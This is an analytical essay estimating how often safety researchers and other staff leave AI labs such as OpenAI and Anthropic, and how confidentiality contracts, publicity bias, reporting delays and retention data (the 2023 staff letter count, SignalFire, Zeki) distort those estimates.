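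In her experience, ordinary confidentiality agreements did more to keep people quiet than non-disparagement clauses. Confidentiality agreements cover everything an employee learns inside the company, so a non-disparagement clause adds a restriction only when the criticism is based on public information. A safety researcher's most useful criticism is usually based on what they learned inside. This may be why departing employees' statements are often general. Leike wrote that his team was sometimes short of computing power, but did not say how much it had asked for or received.

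Barnes also described pressures that aren't written into any contract. A lab can become less keen to collaborate with a critic, enforce its confidentiality rules more strictly against them, or make life harder for their friends who still work there. She added that some researchers would rather be neutral experts than campaigners.

Her explanation is one person's account, and she had sold her OpenAI equity the year before to avoid a conflict of interest, so the company had much less leverage over her than over Kokotajlo. Still, her explanation fits what happened after the releases better than the contract does. If the agreement had been the main obstacle, many more former employees should have criticized the company once they were released from it.

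OpenAI's 2024 changes remain the best guide to the rules that apply to its former staff now. Most of them can criticize the company without risking vested equity. People with mutual non-disparagement agreements still can't, and everyone has to keep internal information confidential. OpenAI may have revised its exit paperwork since then, and confirming that would require a current copy. Recent events suggest that former staff can still criticize the company openly. David Robinson published his reasons for resigning in October 2026, and the three researchers whom OpenAI had just fired answered the company in a long public letter. OpenAI clearly still enforces confidentiality, since it said it fired the three under its rules on sensitive information.

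Barnes wanted labs to clearly protect employees who report safety concerns, even when reporting them means disclosing confidential information. She also liked Christiano's proposal that a lab mark certain public commitments and let its employees attach anonymous corrections to them. A promise to pause development at some level of capability would be a good commitment to mark. Outsiders could then learn about a broken commitment without anyone having to resign.

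### The price of protest in government

AI labs do not publish the figures needed for a publicity rate, but Edward Weisband and Thomas Franck worked out something close to one for politicians and officials in *Resignation in Protest* (1975), their study of twentieth-century resignations from the American and British governments. They counted a resignation as a protest if the official publicly criticized the government under his or her own name between six months before leaving and two years after. *Book Review* (Shapiro, 1976), a rather hostile assessment of the book, gives their main results.

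| | United States | Britain |
|---|---|---|
| Share of resigners who protested publicly | 8.7% | 53.8% |
| Protesters who later regained an equal or higher post | 3% | 45.2% |
| Quiet resigners who later regained an equal or higher post | 20% | 41.7% |

Only 11.8% of American officials who resigned in public protest ever worked in government again, compared with 35.8% of those who left quietly. In Britain, protesting did not hurt later government careers on average. Weisband and Franck thought the countries differed because a British minister who resigns keeps a seat in Parliament, and with it an independent political base and a place to make speeches, whereas an American cabinet member who resigns just loses the job.

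If ten people resigned in each country, a newspaper reader would hear about one protest in the United States and five in Britain. Anyone judging by the number of protests would think the British government was losing people several times as fast.

Shapiro did not think the figures proved Weisband and Franck's claim that protest ruins careers. Someone who resigned quietly might have left on principle or just been tired of Washington. A protester who never returned might have been blacklisted, might have lost the chance when another party took power, or might no longer have wanted a government job. These objections are fair, but they don't affect the 8.7% figure, which only requires counting who spoke out.

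The figure does not carry over directly to AI labs. Weisband and Franck required criticism, so they would have classed Sutskever as a quiet resigner, even though his exit was international news. Counting every exit the press reported would give a higher rate. The consequences of speaking out also differ, because a well-known AI researcher can often find another employer, or pay for a few months of independence, more easily than a former cabinet member can join another cabinet. I would guess that the rate at labs falls somewhere between those of the two countries, but the range from 8.7% to 53.8% is too wide to help much in correcting a turnover estimate.

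The American evidence shows more clearly that a quiet exit can hide a serious disagreement. Davis (2017), in *Muslim Ban or Otherwise*, draws on the same book and says the acceptable way to leave Washington is with a bland statement about health or family and no hint of a dispute. The Intercept (2017) reports that Anthony Lake and three other aides to Henry Kissinger quit around the time of the 1970 invasion of Cambodia, which they opposed, and did not publicize their reason. A count of public protests that year would have missed these four resignations over one of the most disputed decisions of the Vietnam War. Some of the safety researchers who leave AI labs with a friendly note, or with none, may have equally strong objections.

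Customs can also change. Clark (2021), in *Should We Stay or Should We Go*, identified more than 100 federal officials who resigned on principle during Donald Trump's first term, many together with others. Many explained their reasons in letters or newspaper articles. Early in the second term, CREW's *Public servants with nearly 450 years of experience have resigned in protest* counted 72 more. These totals seem high compared with the period that Weisband and Franck studied. But neither is a share of all resignations, so they don't show whether officials had become more willing to protest or more of them were leaving.

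### Two leaders, two messages

The departures of Sutskever and Leike come close to a controlled comparison. The two men led the same team and announced their exits at almost the same time in May 2024, but their public messages were opposite.

In a warm farewell, Sutskever called OpenAI's progress "nothing short of miraculous" and wrote that he was confident the company would build artificial general intelligence that was safe and beneficial. Altman and Greg Brockman posted affectionate tributes, and OpenAI announced the departure on its blog. Leike at first posted only "I resigned," then, three days after Sutskever's announcement, published the thread in which he said that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leadership and that safety had become a lower priority than products.

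Readers began interpreting Leike's two words immediately. Several people Mowshowitz quotes thought the absence of the usual thanks was itself a warning, given what they believed about OpenAI's contracts. They were right that Leike was unhappy. Readers could not have judged William Saunders's reasons for leaving the Superalignment team in February the same way. He announced his resignation on LessWrong, described some of his work, and answered "no comment" when someone asked why he had quit. A researcher with serious concerns and a restrictive contract could have given that reply, but so could one who wanted to be left alone. Saunders did criticize OpenAI in public later that year, but readers could not have predicted that from what he said in February.

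Sutskever's message is hard to interpret. If Piper is right about his mutual agreement, he could not have published a thread like Leike's even if he had agreed with all of it. But a promise not to criticize OpenAI would not have required him to praise it, so he could have left out the sentence about his confidence in the company. Lukas Gloor, another commenter quoted by Mowshowitz, thought that Sutskever had either given in to pressure or was not particularly worried about OpenAI's direction, and both explanations remain possible.

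If Leike had signed a similar agreement and kept to it, the public would have seen two polite exits, and the turnover rate would have been the same. Public explanations therefore come mostly from people who have a grievance and are free to voice it, since people with no complaint have little to post. Ryan Lowe, who left OpenAI around the same time, mentioned "a few projects" and praised Leike as a colleague, and Mowshowitz could find nothing more. This selection makes leavers look angrier in their public resignation letters than they are as a group. Contracts have the opposite effect because they keep some of the angriest people quiet, and it is hard to say how far the two effects cancel out.

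### Who gets noticed

Sutskever was a co-founder and chief scientist, so his exit would have made the news even if he had said nothing. Saunders, from the same team, got a discussion thread on a specialist forum, although both exits count equally toward staff turnover.

The tilt toward senior people matters because leaders may leave at a different rate from everyone else. When Superalignment closed, both of its leaders had left, but they made up only about 7% of the team. A reader who heard only about the leaders would have thought that everyone on the team had left. Senior people are also the most likely to have mutual agreements. Hilton guessed that these covered the founders of Anthropic and perhaps a handful of others who had been senior at OpenAI. The real reasons for the most visible departures may therefore be the hardest to learn.

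Jacob Coxon does not fit this pattern. He trained models and had been at Anthropic for four months when he resigned in September 2026. His post had more than 115 million views, according to Axios' *Scoop*. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* that Leike's thread had 6.1 million views, and that the letter Mrinank Sharma of Anthropic's safeguards team posted in February 2026 had about 1 million in two days. Coxon was the least senior of the three and the only one who was not safety staff, yet his post had about 19 times as many views as Leike's thread.

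Lichtenberg points out that more senior people had been making the same argument since 2023, and suggests that the audience had changed. Few people objected to data centers when Hinton left Google in 2023. By September 2026, polls found that more than 70% of Americans opposed having one built near them, so a warning about AI companies reached people who already disliked those companies. Lichtenberg also draws on the economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who described how repetition can make a claim seem more plausible. Such a cascade can start for trivial reasons, like which accounts share a post first, and can spread a true claim as easily as a false one.

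This explains a single event after the fact, and other factors probably contributed. Axios thought the exit was especially striking because Anthropic had a reputation as the cautious lab, and Nolan observes that most earlier public criticism had targeted OpenAI. Some of Coxon's colleagues also endorsed his warning while keeping their jobs. Still, press interest does seem to depend heavily on conditions outside the lab. Sharma wrote in *Why I Left Anthropic* that he had posted his letter before going to work on his last day, meaning only to say goodbye, and had not expected the invitations from podcasts and news programs that followed.

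Money also affected Coxon's case, though less than Axios' headline about him giving up his equity might suggest. Anthropic's stock starts to vest after six months, so he left two months before he would have owned any. He told Axios that he no longer had anything to gain from raising Anthropic's valuation. He still held equity in OpenAI, which he criticized in the same post. An OpenAI researcher in early 2024 would have had good reason to fear losing such a stake.

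### When the news arrives

Reports differ on which day Coxon posted. Nolan, writing on Wednesday 9 September, put it on Monday. *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026), an Associated Press story from the same day carried by MPR News, put it on Tuesday and said his posts had reached more than 100 million people overnight. Tuesday 8 September is the better date, because exactly one night then passed before the story appeared. A one-day difference doesn't affect a yearly turnover rate, but other gaps between an exit and the news of it are much longer.

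| Person | Lab | Left | Explained in public | Approximate delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mrinank Sharma | Anthropic | February 2026 | Last day at work | None |
| Jan Leike | OpenAI | 16 May 2024 | 17 May 2024 | 1 day |
| Steven Adler | OpenAI | Mid-November 2024 | Late January 2025 | 10 weeks |
| Shaya Zarkesh | Anthropic | Around the end of August 2026 | 1 December 2026 | 3 months |

Adler left OpenAI in 2024 after working on safety there for four years, but the headlines appeared in 2025. Anyone who sorts departures by the date of the news will put his in the wrong year.

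Zarkesh and Coxon left the same company within a few weeks of each other. One had an audience of 100 million by the next morning, while the other attracted almost no attention until December. In *A Letter to My Former Colleagues*, Zarkesh (2026) says he joined Anthropic in October 2024, worked on training models to use computers, and later led a team that built internal research tools. So he was not safety staff either, but his letter is unusually informative about why a person might wait.

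He had resigned partly because he was no longer confident that the world was better off with Anthropic in it. He then spent three months talking to hundreds of people at other labs, in AI safety and in the media, and came away more convinced than when he left. He argues that Anthropic's case for pushing ahead rests on distrust of its rivals, which gives its staff a reason to keep thinking badly of them. He didn't realize how much this had shaped his own reasoning until he was outside the company. He still credits Anthropic for its safety research and for delaying its next large training run. If he had made a statement in August, it would probably have been vaguer and milder, so his stated reasons depend on when he gave them.

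The letter is dated 26 November, with an update dated 1 December. IT之家's *Anthropic离职研究员：阿莫迪和奥尔特曼不妨坐下来好好谈谈* (2026), relaying a report from Business Insider, dates the letter's publication to 1 December. That date fits Zarkesh's mention of the training delay that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced on 30 November. According to 新智元's *顶尖工程师闪辞，痛批Anthropic又当又立！满嘴AI安全，满脑子却不能输* (2026), Zarkesh had nearly finished writing when Amodei's essay came out.

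Zarkesh wrote that recent events had made him feel compelled to speak. If others feel the same way, public explanations will cluster when AI is already in the news, even if the departures were spread over many months. Coxon's post may have directly encouraged others to speak, since he urged researchers at the labs to consider calling for different conditions. Companies and departing staff can also time their announcements. Sutskever and Leike announced their exits just after OpenAI released a major model, GPT-4o. LessWrong commenters speculated, without offering evidence, that OpenAI had timed this to bury the news or that the two men had timed it to attract more attention.

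These delays make it look as if fewer people left in the most recent months than actually did. A list of Anthropic's public departures made at the end of October 2026 would have included Coxon but omitted Zarkesh, who had already left and would have appeared on the same list by December. A careful count would date each exit by the person's last day at work and treat the latest few months as incomplete. It would still need revising whenever someone disclosed an earlier departure, as Zarkesh did in a letter.

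## OpenAI in 2024: turning a list of names into a rate

News stories about safety staff leaving OpenAI in 2024 left out how many people could have left, and two people outside the company tried to supply that number. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked there until April, estimated how many of his colleagues had been working on AGI safety and how many remained. A LessWrong user who writes as orthonormal used a leaked staff letter as a list of everyone at the company and looked for people who had since left. Journalists reported Kokotajlo's figure, but orthonormal's count is more informative in one respect because it also covers employees who did not work on safety.

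### Kokotajlo's estimate

Kokotajlo told Goldman in August 2024 that only about 16 of the about 30 people who had been working on AGI safety at OpenAI were left. That is a loss of about 14 people, or 47%, over several months. He did not think the people who left had coordinated, and described them as "individually giving up".

He was in a good position to know, because he had been a governance researcher at OpenAI since 2022 and still had friends there working on AGI safety. But he had been gone for four months, he gave two round numbers and no full list, and he was by then a prominent critic of the company. It is also unclear whether he counted people who had changed jobs inside OpenAI as departures. He told Goldman that some former members of the Superalignment team had moved to other teams where they could do similar work. If he left any of them out of the 16, fewer than 14 people had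 quit the company.

Goldman's article names 11 people who left: Kokotajlo, Sutskever, Leike, Schulman and seven researchers who attracted much less notice. Adding William Saunders, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, who had also left that year, brings the total to exactly 14, though this may be a coincidence.

OpenAI did not answer Goldman before the article came out. The next day a spokesperson said the company was proud of its safety record and agreed that "rigorous debate" about AI risks was crucial. The statement contained no headcount and neither confirmed nor disputed the estimate. OpenAI could have corrected a badly wrong number in one sentence, so its not doing so is evidence that Kokotajlo was roughly right, but weak evidence, because many companies refuse to discuss staffing whatever the facts are.

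The starting figure has better support. Leike said in a July 2023 interview, *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (Filan, 2023), that the new team had about 20 people and might have 30 by the end of the year. It had about 27 just before it closed in May 2024, after Saunders, Aschenbrenner and Izmailov had left. So Superalignment alone could account for about 30 people. Kokotajlo worked on governance, and if he also counted governance colleagues, the starting group may have been closer to 35 or 40.

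### What 14 out of 30 can support

In a group of 30, each person is 3.3 percentage points, so rounding matters a lot. If "about 30" meant 33 and "about 16" meant 14, the loss was 58%. If the numbers were 27 and 18, it was 33%. The names in Goldman's article provide a check at the low end, since 11 people out of 33 is also a third. A fair reading of the estimate is that the group lost between a third and three-fifths of its people, and even a third is a heavy loss for a research group in less than a year.

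Using the estimate for prediction adds another kind of uncertainty. If each of the 30 had the same chance of leaving and decided independently, 14 exits would give a 95% confidence interval of about 30% to 64% for that chance. The real uncertainty is larger because the decisions were not independent. The resignations of Superalignment's leaders and the closure of the team probably affected many of the others at once, which makes the 14 exits closer to one large event than to 14 separate observations.

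Other writers made the estimate stronger as they repeated it. In October, Fortune (2024) wrote that around half of OpenAI's "safety-focused staff", a much wider group, had left. That autumn, Sherwood News' *OpenAI’s leadership is in upheaval, but overall turnover looks shockingly low* mentioned the loss of half of the "entire AI safety research team" near the top and gave Kokotajlo's actual wording further down. Obsolete cited the August report as saying that more than half of the AGI safety staff had gone, although 14 out of 30 is less than half.

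Broadening "AGI safety" to "safety" changes the departure rate the most. Leike told Filan that what OpenAI used to call practical alignment, making its current models behave well, had spread across many teams and probably involved more than a hundred people. Nobody has published how many of them left in 2024. The table shows how the share who left changes with the group counted.

| Starting group | Size | Leavers | Share |
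|---|---|---|---|
| AGI safety staff, as Kokotajlo counted them | About 30 | About 14 | 47% |
| The same group, counting only Kokotajlo and the ten leavers Goldman named | About 30 | 11 | 37% |
| A wider AGI safety group with more governance staff | 40 (assumed) | About 14 | 35% |
| AGI safety staff plus 100 people on practical alignment | About 130 | About 14, plus any from practical alignment | 11% or more |

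Whether a 47% loss is unusual also depends on turnover in the rest of OpenAI. If 40% of everyone at the company had left in the same months, the safety group would hardly stand out. Kokotajlo's estimate does not cover the rest of the company, but orthonormal's does.

### The staff letter as a roster

OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman on Friday 17 November 2023. By the end of the following Monday, almost all the staff had signed a letter threatening to quit and join Microsoft unless the remaining directors resigned and brought him back. Leaked copies of the letter had 505, then 667, then 702 names.

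Those names made a cohort count possible. In a cohort count, an outsider fixes a list of staff at one date and later checks who on the list has left. Here orthonormal wanted to settle a question on a prediction market, a site where people bet on future events. *How many OpenAI employees who were not among the first 505*, as the market's title began, asked what share of the slower or unwilling signers would still work at OpenAI a year later. The method had five steps:

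1. Fix the roster. Press reports put the staff at 770. The last leaked copy had 702 names, which leaves 68 people who had not yet signed.
2. Sort the roster by speed of signing: 505 early signers, 197 later signers (702 − 505) and the 68.
3. Find people who have left. The main source was a public spreadsheet of OpenAI departures. Many of its entries were wrong, because some people had listed OpenAI as their employer after merely customizing a version of ChatGPT, so orthonormal looked for confirmation elsewhere. Contractors did not count. Recruiters and marketing staff did, since such employees had signed the letter.
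4. Look up each leaver on the leaked copies. A confirmed employee whose name is on none of them belongs to the 68.
5. Divide the leavers in each group by the size of the group.

In May 2024 Quartz worked in the opposite order, starting from well-known people who had left and noting that Leike, Aschenbrenner, Saunders, Kokotajlo and others were missing from the 702 names. That is suggestive, but it can't produce a rate because it leaves out the non-signers who stayed. Starting from the whole staff, as orthonormal did, includes them.

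Most people cite a count from late September 2024, just after OpenAI's chief technology officer, Mira Murati, and two research executives announced their exits. An earlier count dates from between Leike's resignation in May and Schulman's in August.

| Group | Size | Gone in the earlier run | Gone by late September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early signers | 505 | 13 (2.6%) | 24 (4.8%) |
| Later signers | 197 | 10 (5.1%) | 13 (6.6%) |
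| Not signed by the last leak | 68 | 8 (11.8%) | 19 (27.9%) |
| Everyone | 770 | 31 (4.0%) | 56 (7.3%) |

By September, the 68 people who had not signed by the last leak had left at about 5.9 times the rate of the early signers (27.9% ÷ 4.75%). If both groups had left at the same rate, about five of the 68 would have gone, not 19. Chance is very unlikely to explain a gap that big, but with so few exits the ratio is imprecise, with a standard 95% range of about 3.4 to 10.

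In the earlier run the ratio was about 4.6, or 4.0 without one exit that orthonormal had not fully confirmed. Some of the increase in recorded departures among non-signers over the summer came from a more thorough search. Cullen O'Keefe, a policy researcher, had left in April, according to Sherwood News, but he appears only in the September tally. Another non-signer added in September had described his job at OpenAI as ending in March. Two such counts can be compared safely only if the compiler searched equally hard both times.

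An ordinary turnover rate would have hidden much of the loss, because OpenAI grew from about 770 employees to about 1,700 over this period. Dividing the 56 exits by the average headcount of 1,235 would give 4.5%, against 7.3% of the people who were there in November 2023. (The 4.5% leaves out anyone who joined after the letter and quit within months.)

### Objections to the count

Some people may have appeared late on the letter for trivial reasons. One commenter had heard that the sign-up document crashed, so names were added long after people asked. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, also recalled in *OpenAI's president talks about the 5 chaotic days after Sam Altman's firing* that the rush of support temporarily crashed Google Docs. Another commenter on the prediction market, Jonas Vollmer, pointed out that the letter went round late at night. Some employees may also have been away for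 the weekend.

Accidents of timing probably did put some contented employees among the 68, but this strengthens the result because those people lower the group's departure rate. If half of the 68 were asleep or offline and later left at the early signers' rate, they would account for one or two of the 19 exits, and about half of the other 34 people would have left. Accidents could create a false gap only if they happened more often to people who were going to leave anyway.

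It is wrong to call the 68 "refusers", because many of them signed later. The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023) reports that 747 of the 770 had signed by the end of Monday, while orthonormal used a final figure of 737. Depending on the figure, 35 to 45 of the 68 signed within hours or days of the last leak, and only 23 to 33 never did.

A more worrying problem is that nobody has a list of the 68 employees who didn't sign. That number comes from subtracting 702 signers from a headcount of 770, which orthonormal could trace only to unsourced press reports. Early coverage was also inconsistent. Engadget's *Most of OpenAI's staff threatens to quit unless the board resigns* reproduced a post giving the total as 700 but elsewhere put it at about 770. A small error in the total has a large effect on the number of non-signers and therefore on their departure rate.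 If OpenAI had 790 employees, 88 had not signed and their rate was 21.6%, about 4.5 times that of the early signers. If it had 750, 48 had not signed and their rate was almost 40%, about 8.3 times that of the early signers.

A reader also doubted that two of the 19 had been full-time employees. Someone replied that one had described himself as a technical program manager since September 2023 and the other as a research engineer. Removing both lowers the rate to 17 ÷ 68, or 25%, and the ratio to 5.3.

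A harder objection to answer is that the compiler probably heard about some departures more readily than others. Someone who follows AI safety will hear about a departing alignment researcher sooner than about a departing accountant, and the non-signers included many safety staff. Orthonormal had missed seven of the safety researchers Kokotajlo named in August, and then added them to the tally. Four of the seven were non-signers and only one was an early signer. On the prediction market, orthonormal called the totals a loose lower bound because the new names came from a report specifically about safety researchers.

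A separate count limits how much this can matter. Sherwood News asked Live Data Technologies, a company that tracks job changes through LinkedIn and other public sources, to look up all 702 signers. Live Data had no reason to look harder for safety staff, and it found that 41 signers had left by September 2024, compared with orthonormal's 37. Both counts would have missed people with out-of-date profiles. But to bring the early signers up to 27.9%, orthonormal would have had to overlook about 117 exits among them, and Live Data's total rules out an error that large.

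Orthonormal also checked signers less carefully than non-signers. At least in the earlier run, Orthonormal counted signers as gone without further research if the spreadsheet listed them as gone. Any signers wrongly listed as gone would have raised the signers' rate and made the ratio look smaller than it was.

### Nineteen names against fourteen

Alongside the September totals, orthonormal listed 19 leavers from Superalignment and its close collaborators. By coincidence, there were also 19 leavers among the 68 non-signers, but the lists are different. Of the safety leavers, four were early signers, including Sutskever, four were later signers, and 11 had not signed by the last leak.

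Kokotajlo's estimate implies 14 leavers. All 11 people identified in Goldman's article, Kokotajlo included, are among orthonormal's 19, so the disagreement is about the other eight. If Saunders, Aschenbrenner and Izmailov complete Kokotajlo's 14, five people remain:

- O'Keefe, who worked on policy and legal questions
- Sherry Lachman, OpenAI's head of social impact
- the technical program manager whose employment status the reader had questioned
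- Ryan Lowe and Carroll Wainwright

At least three of those five did something other than technical research, and whether they worked "on AGI safety" depends on how broadly the phrase is read. Orthonormal's heading explicitly included policy and governance people who seemed close to the team. The periods also differ, because orthonormal was counting a month later and from November 2023, while Kokotajlo was talking about the past several months. Both figures are approximate too, so "about 30" minus "about 16" could easily be 15 or 16 people.

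Dividing orthonormal's 19 leavers by Kokotajlo's starting group of 30 would give 63%, but this is a mistake because orthonormal's list is broader, and some of the 19 were probably never part of the 30. If the group that matches orthonormal's definition had 40 people, the loss was 48%, almost the same as Kokotajlo's rate, but no one has published that group's size. Neither list independently confirms the other, because seven of orthonormal's names came from Kokotajlo.

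### Safety staff compared with everyone else at OpenAI

Removing orthonormal's 19 safety leavers from the 56 traced exits leaves 37 among the other 730 or 740 employees, or about 5% in ten months. A deliberately cautious estimate for AGI safety staff is 27.5%, which counts only the 11 people from Goldman's article out of a group of 40. Even on those numbers, safety staff left at more than five times the rate of their colleagues. With Kokotajlo's own figures, the ratio would be about nine. Safety specialists were roughly 4% or 5% of the staff but a third of the traced exits.

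The headlines about OpenAI in 2024 were right about AGI safety staff but misleading about the company as a whole. About 93% of the people who worked there during the attempt to remove Altman do not appear among the leavers ten months later. Some exits are missing from the count and would lower that share, but some of those were surely from ordinary jobs. The result also doesn't cover the hundred or more people doing practical alignment work. Any of them who left are probably among the 37, but nobody has counted them separately.

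Much of the higher departure rate among non-signers is explained by how many of them worked on safety. Safety researchers were underrepresented on the letter from the start. That November, LessWrong users checked the names on one OpenAI interpretability paper and found that only five of the nine people still at the company had signed, compared with about 90% of all staff. Without the 11 safety leavers, the remaining non-signers lost 8 people out of at most 57, or at least 14%. That is still about three times the early signers' rate, though it is based on very few exits. One of the eight was the co-founder Andrej Karpathy, who denied leaving over any particular "event, issue or drama".

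It is hard to tell from the counts why people left. Mowshowitz's most charitable interpretation is that people who disagreed with OpenAI's direction felt unwelcome, or came to see their work there as harmful, and chose to go. He also raises the possibility that the company froze them out, which would produce the same counts. Not everyone who didn't sign the letter sided with the board. Leike didn't sign but publicly called for the board to resign. Aschenbrenner also thought it should go, according to Mowshowitz in *OpenAI #8*, but objected that the letter did not ask for an independent replacement, and he described pressure to sign. Obsolete spoke to at least one signer who later changed their mind.

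The year was also unusual because it included both the attempt to remove Altman and the closure of Superalignment. Kokotajlo told Goldman that he had been thinking of leaving before the crisis, and that the removal of three safety-minded board members "sealed the deal". A rate from that period is a poor forecast of turnover at OpenAI in a calmer year, and no evidence about turnover at Anthropic or Google DeepMind, for which nobody had a comparable roster.

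The 2023 letter worked as a staff list because 91% of the company was on the last leaked copy. OpenAI has not produced a comparable list since. In July 2026, staff at several labs signed an open letter asking for the ability to slow AI development. Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* reprints a tally by Andrew Trask, who found 350 signatures from OpenAI against 10,473 people who gave it as their employer on LinkedIn, or 3.3%. Following those 350 signers would show how many outspoken employees leave, but not how that compares with the other 97%.

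## Estimating the departures the public record misses

The count based on OpenAI's 2023 staff letter found that 56 of about 770 employees had left. The rest had either stayed or left without the compiler noticing. Outsiders can easily find some of the exits that don't make the news. So even if most exits are quiet, as many people who follow AI labs assume, an estimate of how many are quiet is not an estimate of how many the count missed.

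### Public, traced and untraced exits

Public departures are the easiest to find. Traced exits take more work. An outsider might notice a changed LinkedIn profile or a new employer's name on a research paper. Another method is to take the author list of an old paper and look up where everyone works now. Zeki Data, a company that tracks technical staff, did this for AlphaFold2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) reports that 13 of the paper's 29 authors had left. *AI Giant With Highest Staff Retention Rate Is Not Google or Meta* (Jackson, 2025) reports that only three of the 14 people who wrote Meta's 2023 paper on its Llama model still worked at the company. Author lists include people who left quietly as well as those whose exits were publicized, but rivals try hard to recruit researchers who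 wrote well-known papers, so those researchers probably leave more often than their colleagues.

Nobody can list the untraced exits. An outsider has to estimate the total number of departures and subtract the known ones.

At least 21 of the 56 traced exits from OpenAI were public departures.

| Group | Traced exits | Public | Quiet |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI safety staff and close collaborators | 19 | 16 | 3 |
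| Everyone else | 37 | 5 | 32 |
| Total | 56 | 21 | 35 |

The 16 in the top row are the 11 people Goldman named in August 2024, plus Saunders, Aschenbrenner, Izmailov, Lowe and O'Keefe. The five in the row below are Andrej Karpathy, Mira Murati, the two research executives who left when she did, and Gretchen Krueger, a policy researcher who posted a thread about her exit. The number of public departures is probably a little higher, since the 35 "quiet" leavers include two executives, Diane Yoon and Chris Clark, whose exits may have made the news.

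Most of the traced exits across the company were therefore quiet, but 16 of the 19 from AGI safety were public. Seven of those 16 attracted little attention until Goldman's article, and without it only nine of the 19 would count as public. For most safety exits to have been quiet, at least 14 more safety staff would have to have left unnoticed, for a total of 33 exits. This is very unlikely, because the whole group had only about 30 to 40 people and Kokotajlo thought that about 16 were still there in August.

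### SignalFire's retention figures

The most widely quoted retention rates for AI labs come from SignalFire (2025), a venture capital firm that invests in AI startups. For people who had joined each company at least two years earlier, it calculated the share still there at the end of their second year. If people leave at a steady rate, the share lost each year is 1 − √(two-year retention).

| Company | Still employed after two years | Implied loss per year |
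|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | 10.6% |
| Google DeepMind | 78% | 11.7% |
| OpenAI | 67% | 18.1% |
| Meta | 64% | 20.0% |

These figures cover all staff, from researchers to recruiters, and SignalFire did not calculate a separate rate for safety teams. Meta's figure is for the whole company because its AI division has no separate LinkedIn page. SignalFire left out xAI because it was too new.

All the data come from public LinkedIn profiles, which people write themselves and may not keep up to date. Someone who leaves a lab and never edits their profile will appear to still work there, which makes retention look too high. Other mistakes, such as a wrong end date, can make it look too low.

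SignalFire uses the same tracking platform to help the companies it invests in hire people, so the report also advertises its data. That gives it no obvious reason to understate OpenAI's retention in particular. A bigger weakness is that SignalFire published percentages without group sizes. Jackson reports that the Anthropic figure covers people hired between 2021, when the company was founded, and early 2023. Pasricha reports in *Pro Weekly* that Anthropic had 85 employees at the start of 2023. If the group had about 85 people, the 95% confidence interval for its 80% retention rate would be roughly 70% to 87%. Anthropic's two-point lead over DeepMind therefore means very little, though its 13-point lead over OpenAI is harder to attribute to chance.

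Press coverage also changed which employees the figures described. *OpenAI and DeepMind are losing engineers to Anthropic* (Nolan, 2025) described the 80% as the retention rate for employees "hired over the last two years". That group would include people who had joined a month earlier and had hardly had time to quit. If OpenAI had hired at an even pace and kept only 67% of such a group, it would be losing about 35% of its staff a year, nearly double the rate in the table. SignalFire's wording and Jackson's dates support the table's lower rate.

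### How many exits did the 2024 count miss?

Suppose SignalFire's rate for OpenAI applied to everyone who worked there in November 2023. The staff-letter count covered ten months, so the expected number of departures is:

770 × (1 − 0.67^(10/24)) ≈ 118

The count traced 56 of them, which leaves 62 untraced, or slightly more than half. But a loss of 10% a year gives a very different answer:

770 × (1 − 0.90^(10/12)) ≈ 65

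In that case only nine exits are missing. Even this gap might be due to chance, because a 10% annual risk could easily produce 56 departures in ten months.

| Assumed loss per year | Expected exits in ten months | Untraced | Untraced share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8.7% | 56 | 0 | 0% |
| 10% | 65 | 9 | 14% |
| 13% | 84 | 28 | 33% |
| 18.1% (SignalFire's OpenAI figure) | 118 | 62 | 53% |
| 20% (SignalFire's Meta figure) | 131 | 75 | 57% |

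The estimate of missing exits depends heavily on the assumed turnover rate. The number of traced exits stays at 56 whatever rate is chosen, so every extra expected departure counts as untraced. Raising the rate from 10% to 18.1% a year increases the expected total by about 80% but makes the number of missing exits almost seven times as large.

The claim that most exits are quiet depends less on the estimated total. With 21 public departures, 32% of exits were public if 65 people left and 18% if 118 did, so at least two-thirds were quiet in both cases. Even if the count missed nobody, 35 of the 56 exits were quiet. The stronger claim, that most exits leave no trace, holds only if the departure rate is close to SignalFire's.

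The 18.1% rate may be too high for this group. It is an average over people's first two years at OpenAI, and the risk of leaving may be lower in the first year than in the second. According to Pasricha, OpenAI had grown to 770 employees from 375 in February of the same year, so more than half the staff had been there for less than about ten months when the letter went round. If those roughly 395 recent hires left at 10% a year and everyone else at 18.1%, the expected total would be 91 exits, of which 35 would be untraced.

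Live Data Technologies also had a much lower figure for OpenAI. It found 41 leavers among the 702 signers, and adding the 19 traced leavers who had not signed by the last leak gives 60 departures, or about 9.3% a year. This is closer to a minimum than an estimate, because Live Data checked profiles in September 2024, before some recent leavers would have updated them. SignalFire published its figures the following May, so more people had had time to update theirs.

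The true rate was probably somewhere between 9% and 18%. If it was 13%, the count missed about a third of all exits, but there is no evidence that 13% is more likely than other rates in that range.

### Newer figures and company disclosures

Zeki's data are more recent than SignalFire's and cover 20,900 people in research and advanced engineering at ten companies. Nolan's 2026 article reports that in 2025 Anthropic hired 22 people for every one who left, while OpenAI hired 5.7 and Meta hired 3. Google DeepMind's ratio fell from about 12 to 1 in the second quarter of 2023 to about 2 to 1 in the third quarter of 2026.

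These ratios of hires to departures don't measure retention. A lab of 100 people that hires 22 and loses one has the same ratio as a lab of 100 that hires 66 and loses three, although the second is losing people three times as fast. DeepMind's ratio could have fallen because it hired fewer people, even if departures didn't increase.

With a growth rate, though, the ratio gives a rough turnover rate. Zeki estimates that OpenAI's research and engineering staff have grown by about 97% a year since 2022. Imagine that OpenAI started 2025 with 100 such staff and grew at that pace:

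1. It gained 97 people overall and ended the year with 197.
2. It hired 5.7 people for each one who left, so each departure came with a net gain of 4.7 people.
3. The number of departures was therefore 97 ÷ 4.7, or about 21.
4. Average headcount was 148.5, so turnover was about 14%.

The same calculation for Anthropic, with growth of 152% a year, gives turnover of about 4%. Both results are shaky because they combine an average growth rate over several years with a hiring ratio for one year. If OpenAI's technical staff grew by only 50% in 2025, its turnover was about 8.5%. Still, 14% falls between the two rates in the worked estimate, and it comes from a different company's data. Zeki leaves out managers, executives and non-technical staff, so its figures would exclude many people who work on safety policy. It also does not report safety researchers separately.

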